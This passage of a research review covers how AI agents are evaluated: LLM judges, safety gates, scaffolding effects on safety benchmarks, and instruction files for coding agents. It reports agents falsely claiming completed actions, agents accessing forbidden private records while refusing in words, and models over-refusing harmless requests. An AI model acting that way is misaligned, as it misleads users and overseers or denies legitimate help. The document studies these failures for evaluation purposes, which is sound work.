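Giving the small judge complete transcripts made almost no difference. Without the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, did better than the small judge but still passed more than half of the forbidden writes. With the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden writes but failed 40 of the 55 runs that were correct in every respect according to the human labels. A grader that failed every run would also catch all 11, so catching them is of little use unless the grader can also recognize correct runs.

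The write rule's result on the 11 runs is perfect largely because of how Im defined them. A run counted as a confirmed forbidden write only if an unexpected write had occurred, which is what the rule detects. A broader test uses all 53 runs in which, according to the human labels, the agent made the wrong decision about a write. The final-state check marked 40 of these as failed, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy marked 34, the write rule 24, and the original judge 8. In most of the runs that the write rule missed, a write was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

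A company can't simply replace its judge with the final-state check, because real customers' requests don't come with a stored correct database to compare against. The write rule needs less preparation, because someone only has to specify whether each type of request should lead to a write.

### What the gates did

Without gates, the agents made forbidden writes in 58 of 300 airline runs and 2 of 240 retail runs. The airline policy requires the agent to refuse requests under many conditions, while few of the retail tasks call for a refusal. The gates therefore had almost no forbidden writes to prevent in retail, but they could still block legitimate requests.

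Im compared runs with all three gates to runs with none, separately for each agent in each domain. The clearest sign of a benefit came from GPT-4.1 mini on the airline tasks. In 11 matched pairs of runs, the agent made a forbidden write only without the gates, and in 4 pairs only with them. This difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.121).

The strongest result was in the opposite direction. For GPT-4.1 on the retail tasks, adding the gates turned 17 successes into failures and 4 failures into successes, where success means passing the write rule. With 120 runs in each condition, the net loss of 13 successes is a fall of 10.8 percentage points. The p-value was 0.030, so a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the gates had no effect. But this was the smallest p-value from eight tests, and with that many tests, one is fairly likely to be this low by chance.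 The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.240. The study therefore doesn't establish that the gates helped or harmed either agent.

Two of the retail runs show how a gate can cause a failure. The checker received only the 20 most recent messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. If the result exceeded 6,000 characters, it received only the last 8 messages.

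In one run, the agent tried to make a legitimate change to an order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so truncation removed it. The checker rejected the change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The software then ended the run. In the other run, long tool results reduced the checker's view to 8 messages, which no longer included the customer's identity check. The checker rejected the customer's legitimate requests three times, and the agent gave up.

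This fault was more likely to matter in retail, where 59.4% of tool results exceeded 800 characters, than in the airline domain, where 27.5% did. Im didn't count how many of the 17 lost successes it caused, or rerun the experiment with a repaired checker. The results apply to these particular gates, and a checker with complete evidence might do better.

### Blindness to harm, but no demonstrated reversal

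The LLM judge passed both traced runs, and the final-state check failed both. In each, the conversation stayed polite, but the customer didn't get a change they were entitled to. A company that relied on this judge would have missed both failures.

The study shows that a judge can miss harm, but these two runs don't show that the judge would have reported an overall benefit from the gates. Im calculates the gates' effects only with the write rule, not with the final-state check or either judge. Even if the judge had shown a small gain in the retail group, the loss under the write rule would be too uncertain to establish that the two graders disagree about the gates' effect on new runs.

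The judge marked only 95 of the 2,160 runs as failures, an average of about 5 in each group of 120, so its verdicts could hardly have shown a large effect in either direction. Im has released the runs and every grader's verdicts, so other researchers can calculate the missing effects without running the agents again.

### How a judge's errors can reverse an effect

A judge that makes the same errors on both versions of an agent shrinks the measured difference between them. A judge can reverse that difference only if it makes different errors on the two versions.

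Two quantities describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly failed runs that it fails. If an agent's true success rate is p, the judge passes

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

of its runs. The first part counts correct passes and the second counts mistaken ones. If J stands for sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, this simplifies to

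J × p + (1 − specificity).

Let p₀ be the true success rate of the original agent and p₁ that of the modified agent. If the judge is equally accurate on both, the term (1 − specificity) cancels when one pass rate is subtracted from the other, and the observed effect is J × (p₁ − p₀). J is positive for any judge that does better than guessing, so the observed effect has the correct sign. With J = 0.85, a true gain of 2 points appears as 1.7 points.

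Now suppose that the judge's sensitivity is lower by d on the treated agent, perhaps because the agent writes in an unfamiliar style. The judge then passes (J − d) × p₁ + (1 − specificity) of the treated agent's runs, and the difference becomes

observed effect = J × (p₁ − p₀) − d × p₁.

A small loss of sensitivity, d, can reverse the sign of the observed effect because it applies to all the treated agent's successes, while the true effect may be only a few points. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which give a J of 0.85. If the true success rate rises from 63% to 65% and the judge's sensitivity falls by 3 points on the treated agent, the observed effect is 0.85 × 0.02 − 0.03 × 0.65 = −0.0025, or −0.25 points. The modification therefore appears slightly harmful even though it helped. In this case, any loss of sensitivity above about 2.6 points would reverse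 the sign.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) derives the general form of this equation and gives the same numerical example. Grading more tasks doesn't remove the error, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong value more precise. If a team observes an effect of −0.25 points and knows only that sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most 3 points between the two versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. Human labels on runs from both versions can narrow this range.

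Im's results allow a rough estimate of J for a real judge. By the human labels, the agents handled the request correctly in about 57% of the runs. Combining this with the judge's error rates gives a sensitivity of about 0.97 and a specificity of about 0.08, so J is about 0.04. A true gain of 10 points would appear as less than half a point. The estimate rests on 120 labelled runs and could be off by several hundredths, but it is far below the 0.85 in the example. With a J this low, even a small difference in how the judge treats two agents could determine which one appears better.

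### A reversal on web tasks

The winner did change on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 runs in which four agents carried out tasks on websites. Huang compared experts' labels of whether each run had succeeded with labels from a GPT-4o mini judge. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under the experts' labels, while one based on GPT-4o ranked first under the judge's. Of the six pairs of agents, the judge reversed only this one.

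The judge passed 18.0% of the runs that the experts had failed, and it overestimated the general success rate by 7.9 points. A rule-based grader failed 42.3% of the runs that the experts had passed, underestimated success by 8.6 points, and reversed the order of one pair.

Claude led narrowly by the experts' labels, 33.9% to 32.8%. When Huang gave equal weight to the three groups of tasks that all four agents had attempted, the scores became 30.0% and 27.6%. The 95% intervals around these two scores overlap heavily, so the experts' labels are weak evidence that Claude would win on new tasks.

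Huang's figures imply a J of roughly 0.64 for the GPT-4o mini judge, so by the equation a true lead of 1.1 points shrinks to about 0.7. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's runs failed, so GPT-4o would come out ahead if the judge mistakenly passed failed runs just over one percentage point more often for GPT-4o than for Claude.

### Why some agents may benefit from a lenient judge

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) offers evidence on what misleads judges, using 9,876 saved tau2-bench runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent told the customer that it had completed an action when the database showed otherwise. Advani calls this false success. The rate was only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result on their phone.

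Advani asked five LLM judges to separate false successes from real ones and measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even one containing the full task specification. Phrases that claim completion made the judges more likely to call a task completed, whether or not it was. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data, which suggests that the transcripts contain evidence the judges did not use.

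False success also ranged from 13% of failed runs for one model to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If a judge is more likely to pass a failed run when the agent claims success than when it admits failure, the judge's specificity will be lower on agents that make more false claims. This adds a second distortion to the observed effect, equal to the loss of specificity multiplied by the treated agent's failure rate.

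Suppose a new prompt makes an agent sound more confident but lowers its true success rate from 67% to 65%. The judge's sensitivity stays at 0.90, but its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The drop in true success lowers the measured pass rate by 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points, while the extra mistaken passes raise it by 0.10 × 35 = 3.5 points, so the measured pass rate rises by 1.8 points. Advani didn't test such a change, so the example shows only how differences in false claims could reverse a comparison.

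### The judge's design and the use of its verdicts

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it errs more often by passing wrong answers or by failing correct ones. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judge designs, which combined ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design judged whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct. Accuracy averaged 96.5% across the designs and never fell below 92.7%. Leniency, measured as the share of errors that were mistaken passes, was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one.

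Replacing the model could reverse the direction of the errors. On 124 questions where almost all the designs agreed, all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were mistaken passes, while all of GPT-5.5's were mistaken fails. Reasoning effort had no detectable effect on accuracy or leniency.

The high accuracy of these judges may not carry over to agents' runs. They had the correct answer and assessed only a short response, whereas a judge of a customer-service run must work out what should have happened and whether it did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also took most of their reference verdicts from near-unanimous votes among the same judges, which could hide shared errors. Their results on leniency are more useful here, because two research groups could choose judges that are equally accurate but differ in leniency, and so disagree about a small difference between agents. More detailed instructions made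 most of these judges stricter. In Im's study, the policy document made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter but not the two older models.

A judge may flag a problem without affecting the final score. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic release check failed none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected fault in 125. The release check did not use these notes or the judge's quality scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. This small case study covers only one company's system, but it shows why an evaluator has to check how the software uses a judge's verdicts as well as whether the verdicts are correct.

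## Safety scores and what they read: answers, actions and answer format

Developers usually test a language model's safety by sending it single questions and grading the replies, but many customers use the model inside a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured whether scaffolds make models less safe. One of three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points. But it raised the score on one of the four benchmarks, and on two others, restoring answer options that the scaffold had dropped recovered more than half of the loss.

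Gringras summarized an earlier version of the paper in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. An October 2026 revision of the paper removes faulty records and corrects several of the post's figures.

### Three scaffolds and four meanings of "safe"

Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered 2,617 test items directly and through each of three scaffolds. This produced 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. The scaffolds were:

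- **ReAct.** The model can reason and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question before it answers.
- **Multi-agent.** A second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model (workers) answer them, and a final call combines the results.

None of these scaffolds could change anything outside the conversation, so the study tests answers, not actions. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for a negligible effect. Map-reduce had larger effects, in both directions.

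| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Direct answers | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 83.5% | −19.3 points |
| BBQ | Choosing the correct answer about people in a short passage, or "unknown" if the passage doesn't say | 90.8% | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | Not siding with the user's stated opinion | 33.8% | +0.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones | 74.5% | +8.4 |

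The gain in the last row isn't clearly an improvement in safety, because 375 of the 500 requests are harmless. A scaffold that lowered the refusal rate by 10 points on all requests would gain 7.5 points on the harmless ones and lose 2.5 on the harmful ones, so the score would rise by 5. Under map-reduce, Llama 4's refusal rate on the harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

The average change in sycophancy was small, but individual models showed large changes in opposite directions. Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. One possible reason is that Opus 4.6 copied the user's politics, values or opinions into its sub-questions on about half the items, while Llama 4 did so on about a quarter. Both models gave more sycophantic answers on those items.

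The choice of grader could also reverse a result on saved answers. One exploratory measure of DeepSeek V3.2's handling of borderline requests fell by 14.2 points when a program graded the answers by searching for refusal phrases, but rose by 3.6 points when an LLM judge graded them.

### Questions that lost their answer options

All the benchmarks except XSTest and OR-Bench use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce changed the form of those questions. Suppose a passage says that Robert, 25, and Margaret, 80, were in a phone shop, and the question is which of them needed help. The options are Robert, Margaret and "not answerable", and the last is correct. A worker might receive only the sub-question "Who is more likely to need help with a phone?", with no reminder that it can decline to choose. The final call includes the original options, but it also includes the worker's guess.

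Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found that answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers.

A separate experiment measured how much the options matter. Five models answered 220 items with options and again as open-ended questions.

| Items | With options | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
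| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The post had reported a BBQ gap of 16.2 points, more than three times the revised figure. The two formats were also graded differently: a program extracted the multiple-choice answers, and an LLM judge assessed the open-ended ones. The judge had separate instructions for each benchmark, and the revised paper accepts that the judge could have been lenient on the safety items alone. The post had argued that a lenient judge would have raised all the open-ended scores, including those for MMLU.

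The format also changed which model ranked first. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with options, and Opus 4.6 led by 75.0% to 60.0% without them. Each lead is only about two standard errors because there were 70 items. The models also wrote new answers for the second format, so the reversal is not purely an effect of the scoring rule.

### What remained after restoring the options

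The post concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding." Part of its evidence came from a scaffold that sent the whole question to three workers and combined their answers. With options, this scaffold and direct answering each produced 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100. Without options, the scaffold produced 837 and direct answering produced 843. This scaffold never splits the question, so these results don't measure the effect of splitting.

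A better test gives every map-reduce worker the original answer options. Five models each answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items. Of the 1,000 answers, 854 were safe when the models answered directly, 681 under ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost safe answers, or about 60%, which left the safety rate 7 percentage points below direct answering. Recovery ranged from 91% for Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4.

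Even the 60% may not be due to format alone, because the new version also told workers to consider the options. The evidence supports a large effect of format on these two benchmarks, but not the post's stronger conclusion.

### Do the benchmarks agree on which model is safest?

According to the post, models' safety rankings "reverse completely" from one benchmark to another. The paper's figures show less disagreement than that. Five models have usable results on all four benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 appears to rank first among them on each one when the models answer directly. (Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which may have favoured it.)

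Some pairs of models below it do change order between benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scores 42.5% on sycophancy to Llama 4's 11.0%, but the published rates imply it scores about 55% on XSTest and OR-Bench to Llama 4's 82%, largely because it refused 57.1% of the harmless requests. With 500 items in each benchmark, these gaps are far too large to be chance.

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in results each factor explains. The scaffold explained 0.4% and the benchmark 19.3% in the post, and the revised shares are 0.5% and 15.1%. The benchmark's share is large mainly because some benchmarks are harder than others, which would be true even if they all ranked the models identically. It is more relevant to compare overall differences among models, which explain 1.5%, with the tendency of particular models to do well or badly on particular benchmarks, which explains 1.9%. Effects in individual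 cases can also be large even though the scaffold's overall share is small. For example, DeepSeek V3.2's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

The generalizability coefficient, G, measures whether a model's average over these benchmarks and scaffolds would hold up on others of the same kind. It is

G = V ÷ (V + E),

where V is the variance of the models' true averages and E is the error variance that comes from using a limited set of benchmarks and scaffolds. With four of each,

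E = (model-by-benchmark variance ÷ 4) + (model-by-scaffold variance ÷ 4) + (remaining variance ÷ 16).

G is 1 if the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds has no effect on the differences between models, and 0 if the models' true averages don't differ. It is roughly the expected correlation between the models' averages on this set of tests and their averages on another set of the same size.

The post reported a G of 0, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752. After the exclusions, the estimate is 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. At that estimate, V is about 0.00069, which implies an E of about 0.0021. The corresponding standard deviations are about 2.6 points for the models' true averages and about 4.5 points for the error from the choice of tests.

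The interval is wide because the calculation uses only five models. It doesn't justify basing a release decision on a model's average safety score. But it doesn't establish the post's claim that no composite index "achieves non-zero measurement reliability," which would make such an average worthless. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and Gringras projects 0.51 for a study with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. G applies only to the average, so a low value doesn't undermine a comparison of two models on a single benchmark.

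### Instructions to review for bias

The post also reports that adding "review for bias" to a chain of prompts makes bias worse. Gringras gave each of the six models 300 BBQ items through four-call chains that differed only in wording. A minimal version changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in every model, from 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 up to 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA.

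Most of the loss on BBQ came from items where the passage contains the answer. On those items, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The models had mostly become too cautious, so it is misleading to describe the result as "worse bias".

The multi-agent scaffold, whose critic also looks for bias, had opposite effects on the two halves of BBQ. It raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on items where "unknown" is correct, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on the others. An evaluator who scored only the "unknown" items would conclude that the critic helped.

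### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent with tools can refuse a request in its reply and still carry it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as assistants in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Simulated tools gave each assistant access to private data, which users tried to obtain with direct requests, false claims of authority and other tricks. In one run, the assistant replied that it had to follow data-protection rules but also requested and exported forbidden records.

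Cartagena and Teixeira scored each run's text and actions separately. They counted the text as safe if the final reply contained a refusal and no private data, and the actions as safe if the agent attempted no forbidden tool call. Masters and colleagues later reanalysed the 17,420 published runs and found 4,855 with safe text. Of those, 1,002 (20.6%) included a forbidden call.

The original paper's main metric, GAP, already measures the combination of safe text and a forbidden call, although Masters and colleagues present this analysis as missing from that paper. Cartagena and Teixeira also report how often safe text came with a forbidden call for particular models and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the agent). The rate ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under a prompt that stressed safety to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 under one that encouraged tool use. The pooled 20.6%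 is new, but it does not show this range.

The two scores can also rank two models in opposite orders on the same runs. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2's text was safe in 35% of runs, and the published rates imply about 23% for Grok 4.1 Fast. But Grok avoided forbidden calls in 24% of runs, compared with 16% for GPT-5.2.

Some of the 1,002 cases are less alarming than they seem. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and told the agent why. These runs must account for roughly half of the cases, since the original paper reports 511 in the other two-thirds. An agent whose call has just failed may tell the user that it can't help, and the text score counts this as a refusal.

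Avoiding tools also improves the action score. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, against 21% to 33% for the other models, but it used no tools in 74%. Among runs with at least one tool call, it made no forbidden call in 24%, against 11% to 15% for the others. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude leads mainly because it avoids tools. However, the requests were harmful, so using no tools was often the right response, and leaving out those runs removes many of Claude's successes. To find out whether Claude is too reluctant to use tools, an evaluator would also need to measure how often it completes legitimate requests.

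### Different properties or a measurement error?

One can accept all these disagreements between scores without calling any of them an error. Refusing in words and avoiding forbidden actions are different properties, as are resisting flattery and knowing facts, so their scores need not match.

Both graders' results on the GAP data are defensible, because the replies did contain refusals and the agents did attempt forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that the calls come before the final reply, so an agent may look up private records and then decide not to pass them on. That run is unsafe if the score covers opening records without permission, but safe if it covers only whether the user received private data. It is a mistake to infer an agent's actions from its refusals, and the 79.3% rate for GPT-5.2 shows how badly that inference can fail.

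*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) avoids the timing problem by giving five models the same requests in a plain chat and again with tools. Under standard prompting, each model made unsafe tool calls for between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat. These calls were more likely when an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker. Restoring the signal to its level in the chat prevented only some of them, mostly by stopping the model from using tools. This supports the view that refusing and acting safely are partly separate abilities, so a chat test can't replace a test of actions.

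The defence also explains much of the disagreement between Gringras's benchmarks. GPT-5.2 can resist flattery better than Llama 4 and still refuse too many harmless requests. A low G is therefore a reason to report the four scores separately, and it doesn't show that any benchmark is faulty.

It is less convincing for answer format, because both versions of the sycophancy items are meant to measure the same property, and two valid measures of one property should rank models similarly. If the reversal between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 persists with more items, then either picking an independent answer from a list is a different skill from producing one, or at least one grader makes errors. A company whose customers will ask open questions has more reason to use the open-ended version, provided people have checked a sample of the judge's verdicts.

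## Instruction files for coding agents: success, time and cost

A software team can change how a coding agent behaves, without changing its model or software, by adding a file of instructions to the project. The agent receives the file's text at the start of a run. The file is usually called AGENTS.md, but Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has its own version, CLAUDE.md. The AGENTS.md website compares the file to a README, the introduction that programmers write for one another. The site's sample file lists commands for installing the project and running the tests, and style rules such as "Single quotes, no semicolons". Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects. The median length of a project's instructions was 818 words.

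An evaluator can isolate the effect of an instruction file by running the same agent on the same task and the same version of the code, with and without the file. Three studies from 2026 did this and seem to disagree. In the first, agents with the file finished sooner. In the second, they cost more and succeeded about as often. The third found no clear effect on success. The disagreement could be a case of metric-dependence, since the studies measured different outcomes, but they also used different tasks, agents and files.

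### Three experiments with and without the file

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues' January 2026 study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, used one agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.2-Codex. The tasks were 124 code changes that developers had already accepted into 10 projects, each with at most 100 lines and five files. For each change, the researchers restored the code to its earlier state, had a language model write a task description, and ran the agent with and without the project's own AGENTS.md. They recorded time and tokens but didn't test whether the agent's code worked. They inspected the outputs for 50 tasks by hand to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt.

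In February, researchers at ETH Zurich published a study of four agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open-weight model. They used tests to determine whether each task was solved. The first task set was SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. Its projects have no instruction files, so the researchers had language models write them. The second was a new set of 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written their own files, so the researchers could compare the agents' results with no file, a model-written file and the developers' file.

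Khatri's July study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python projects. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: no instructions, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and a set of reference pages that the agent could open as needed. Hidden tests graded all 288 runs.

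| Outcome | Lulla and colleagues (January) | ETH Zurich (February) | Khatri (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Not tested | Model-written files: −0.6 and −1.8 points on the two task sets. Developers' files: +2.4 points | Full file: +2 points for Claude Code, −2 for Codex |
| Time or steps | Time: mean −20.3%, median −28.6% | About 2.5 to 4 more steps per task | Claude Code about 24% faster on one project. Codex within 4% |
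| Tokens or cost | Output tokens: mean −20.1%, median −16.6% | Cost: +20% and +23% with model-written files, up to +19% with developers' files | Codex's output tokens within 4% |
| Testing by the agent | Not measured | More tests | Fewer runs of the full test suite by Claude Code on one project |

### Little change in success

Averaged over the four agents in the ETH Zurich study, model-written files lowered the success rate from 48.8% to 48.3% on SWE-bench Lite and from 59.6% to 57.8% on the new tasks. The developers' files raised the rate on the new tasks to 62.0%, but a gain of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The evidence that the developers' files beat the model-written ones is stronger (p = 0.038). Model-written files may have added little because they repeated the projects' other documentation. When the researchers deleted that documentation and reran three of the agents,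 the model-written files raised success by about 2.7 points.

Khatri found even smaller differences. Claude Code passed 25 of 45 runs with the full file, compared with 24 without it, and Codex passed 29 of 51 with the file, compared with 30 without it. Resampling the tasks gave 95% intervals that excluded differences of 10 percentage points or more for Claude Code and 15 or more for Codex.

These bounds make the result look more certain than it is. Khatri's simulations suggest that an experiment of this size would miss a true effect of 30 points 43% of the time. Most of the tasks passed on every attempt or failed on every attempt, whatever the instructions. Resampling such tasks produces a narrow interval but can't show how other tasks would respond. Khatri therefore calls the result a bounded null and doesn't claim to have proved that the file has no effect.

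A fourth experiment, reported in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), appears to show a benefit from rule files. It tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which the agent had solved once or twice in three screening attempts. The agent solved 50.0% of them without rules and between 56.9% and 63.8% with each of seven rule files. Rules drawn at random from other people's projects did as well as rules chosen by experts, so the content hardly seemed to matter.

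But none of the seven files gave significantly different results from having no rules. Zhang and colleagues argue that seven gains out of seven are unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), but all seven comparisons share one baseline, and a baseline that was low by chance would make every file look helpful. In their second experiment, on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without any rules, which is as good as its results with most of the rule files in the first.

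### Faster in one study, dearer in another

In the January study, the mean running time fell from 163 to 130 seconds with the file, and the median fell from 99 to 70. The agents also wrote fewer tokens. Lulla and colleagues speculate that agents need to explore less because the file describes the project's layout.

The ETH Zurich researchers looked for this saving and didn't find it. Agents with the instruction file took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file as agents without it, and GPT-5.1 mini took more. The extra cost came largely from agents following the file's instructions, which often told them to run more tests and read more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't.

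An instruction can also save work. In one of Khatri's three projects, a compiler called opshin, the AGENTS.md file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the instructions, 2.44 times with the full file in its prompt, and 1.67 times when the same text was on a page it could open. Its mean running time fell from 45 minutes without the instructions to 34 minutes with either version. The warning could plausibly have saved time by discouraging full test runs, but the evidence is thin. Khatri noticed the pattern while exploring the data, the paired comparison covers only four tasks (p = 0.25), and nearly half of the reduction came from one of them. On another project, Claude Code was 82 seconds slower with instructions.

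### How much of the disagreement is due to the metric?

The January study didn't measure success, so it can't contradict the other two on that point. An agent that finishes sooner may still solve the same number of tasks, or it may have skipped a check that it needed, and time and token counts would not show which.

The conflict over cost is harder to explain. Let T be the January change in mean running time, C₁ the January change in mean cost, and C₂ the February change in mean cost with developers' files. Then

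T − C₂ = (T − C₁) + (C₁ − C₂).

The first bracket compares two metrics on the same runs, so it measures the effect of changing the metric. The second compares one metric across two studies, so it combines the effects of tasks, agents, files and chance.

Lulla and colleagues don't report C₁, but its range can be calculated from their token counts. AI companies charge different prices for new input, cached input (text already processed in an earlier request) and output. According to Khatri, Codex includes cached input in its input count, so subtracting cached input from that count gives the new input. On average, new input fell by 6.5%, cached input by 10.0% and output by 20.1%. Whatever the three prices were, the mean cost must have fallen by between 6.5% and 20.1%.

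T is −20.3%, so switching from time to cost accounts for at most 14 percentage points of the gap between the studies. Measured by mean cost, the January study still shows a saving and the other study an increase.

The choice between means and medians matters more for the January result. With the file, mean input tokens fell by 9.7%, but the median for the same runs rose by 3.4%. The file probably shortened a few very expensive runs and left typical ones much as they were. A team's total bill depends on the mean, but a drop in the mean that comes from a few runs is unreliable, and only the reductions in time and output tokens were statistically significant. The saving in cost is therefore much less certain than the saving in time.

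Khatri suggests that the two earlier studies disagree partly because one used Codex and the other used Claude models. But the ETH Zurich study also included Codex, and GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens (text a model generates while working out what to do) with developers' files. Codex wrote about 20% fewer output tokens in January, and its output barely changed in July. The agent software was the same and the measures are closely related, so neither the metric nor the brand of agent is enough to explain the disagreement.

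The remaining possible explanations are differences in the tasks and the files. The January tasks were small, with a median running time of under two minutes. Lulla and colleagues also kept only files that covered the project's purpose, structure and conventions, which 26 of 89 candidate projects had. Better files on easier tasks might well save time where ordinary files don't, but no study has varied the files and the tasks separately.

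### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would give several agents both January's small changes and February's longer issues. For every run, it would record whether hidden tests passed, the running time, the number of each type of token, and the cost at fixed prices. The metric would explain the conflict if the instruction file reduced time but raised cost on the same runs, and the tasks would explain it if the file lowered cost on small changes but raised it on larger ones. Varying the file within each project, for example by removing the description of the code's layout, would test how its contents affect the results.

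Each agent would need repeated runs with no file, with the developers' file, and with an irrelevant file of similar length as a placebo. Without the placebo, an evaluator can't tell whether the agent benefited from the advice or, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, merely from being given some rules.

Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point change in success would take 120 to 200 tasks, and that repeating tasks is a poor substitute for adding more. The required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting the 2.4-point gain that ETH Zurich estimated for developers' files would take about 2,000 to 3,500 tasks. Detecting differences in time and cost may take far fewer.

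Using only tasks that an agent sometimes solves would make the experiment more sensitive, but the tasks must be chosen separately for each agent. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six had mixed results for one agent and uniform results for the other. The average on such tasks also won't match the average on a team's ordinary work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an average near zero can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others, so the results should be broken down by project and type of task.

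### Keeping or deleting the file

For a team that mostly gives its agent small changes and wants them done quickly, the January study is a reason to keep an instruction file written by developers. The team should still check that the code passes its tests and that the bill hasn't gone up.

The ETH Zurich results are a stronger argument against automatically generating a file for a project that already has good documentation than against using one written by developers. With generated files, the agents cost a fifth more and solved no more tasks. It may be enough to trim a generated file rather than drop it. When the researchers removed the section on testing, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no detectable change in success. For developers' files, the best estimate is a small gain in success for up to 19% more money, which may or may not be worthwhile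 depending on the value of a solved task to the team.

Khatri's result gives some support for including a short warning about a slow or wasteful command in an instruction file, but no reason to expect that a general guide will help agents complete tasks they otherwise fail. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had mostly made design or implementation mistakes. One built an entire optimization step correctly except for a bug, which no list of project conventions would have prevented.

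Many teams also want things from an agent that hidden tests don't check. Zarzycki estimates that 74.4% of projects with instructions include rules on code conventions and quality, and some have rules on how to word a commit message (the note that accompanies a saved change). The ETH Zurich study found that agents generally follow such instructions, so a file can be worth its cost even if the success rate doesn't change. Teams have to keep the file up to date, though, because agents may follow outdated instructions even where the code contradicts them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) addresses this problem.

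## Elaborate agent designs against repeated simple calls, with cost counted

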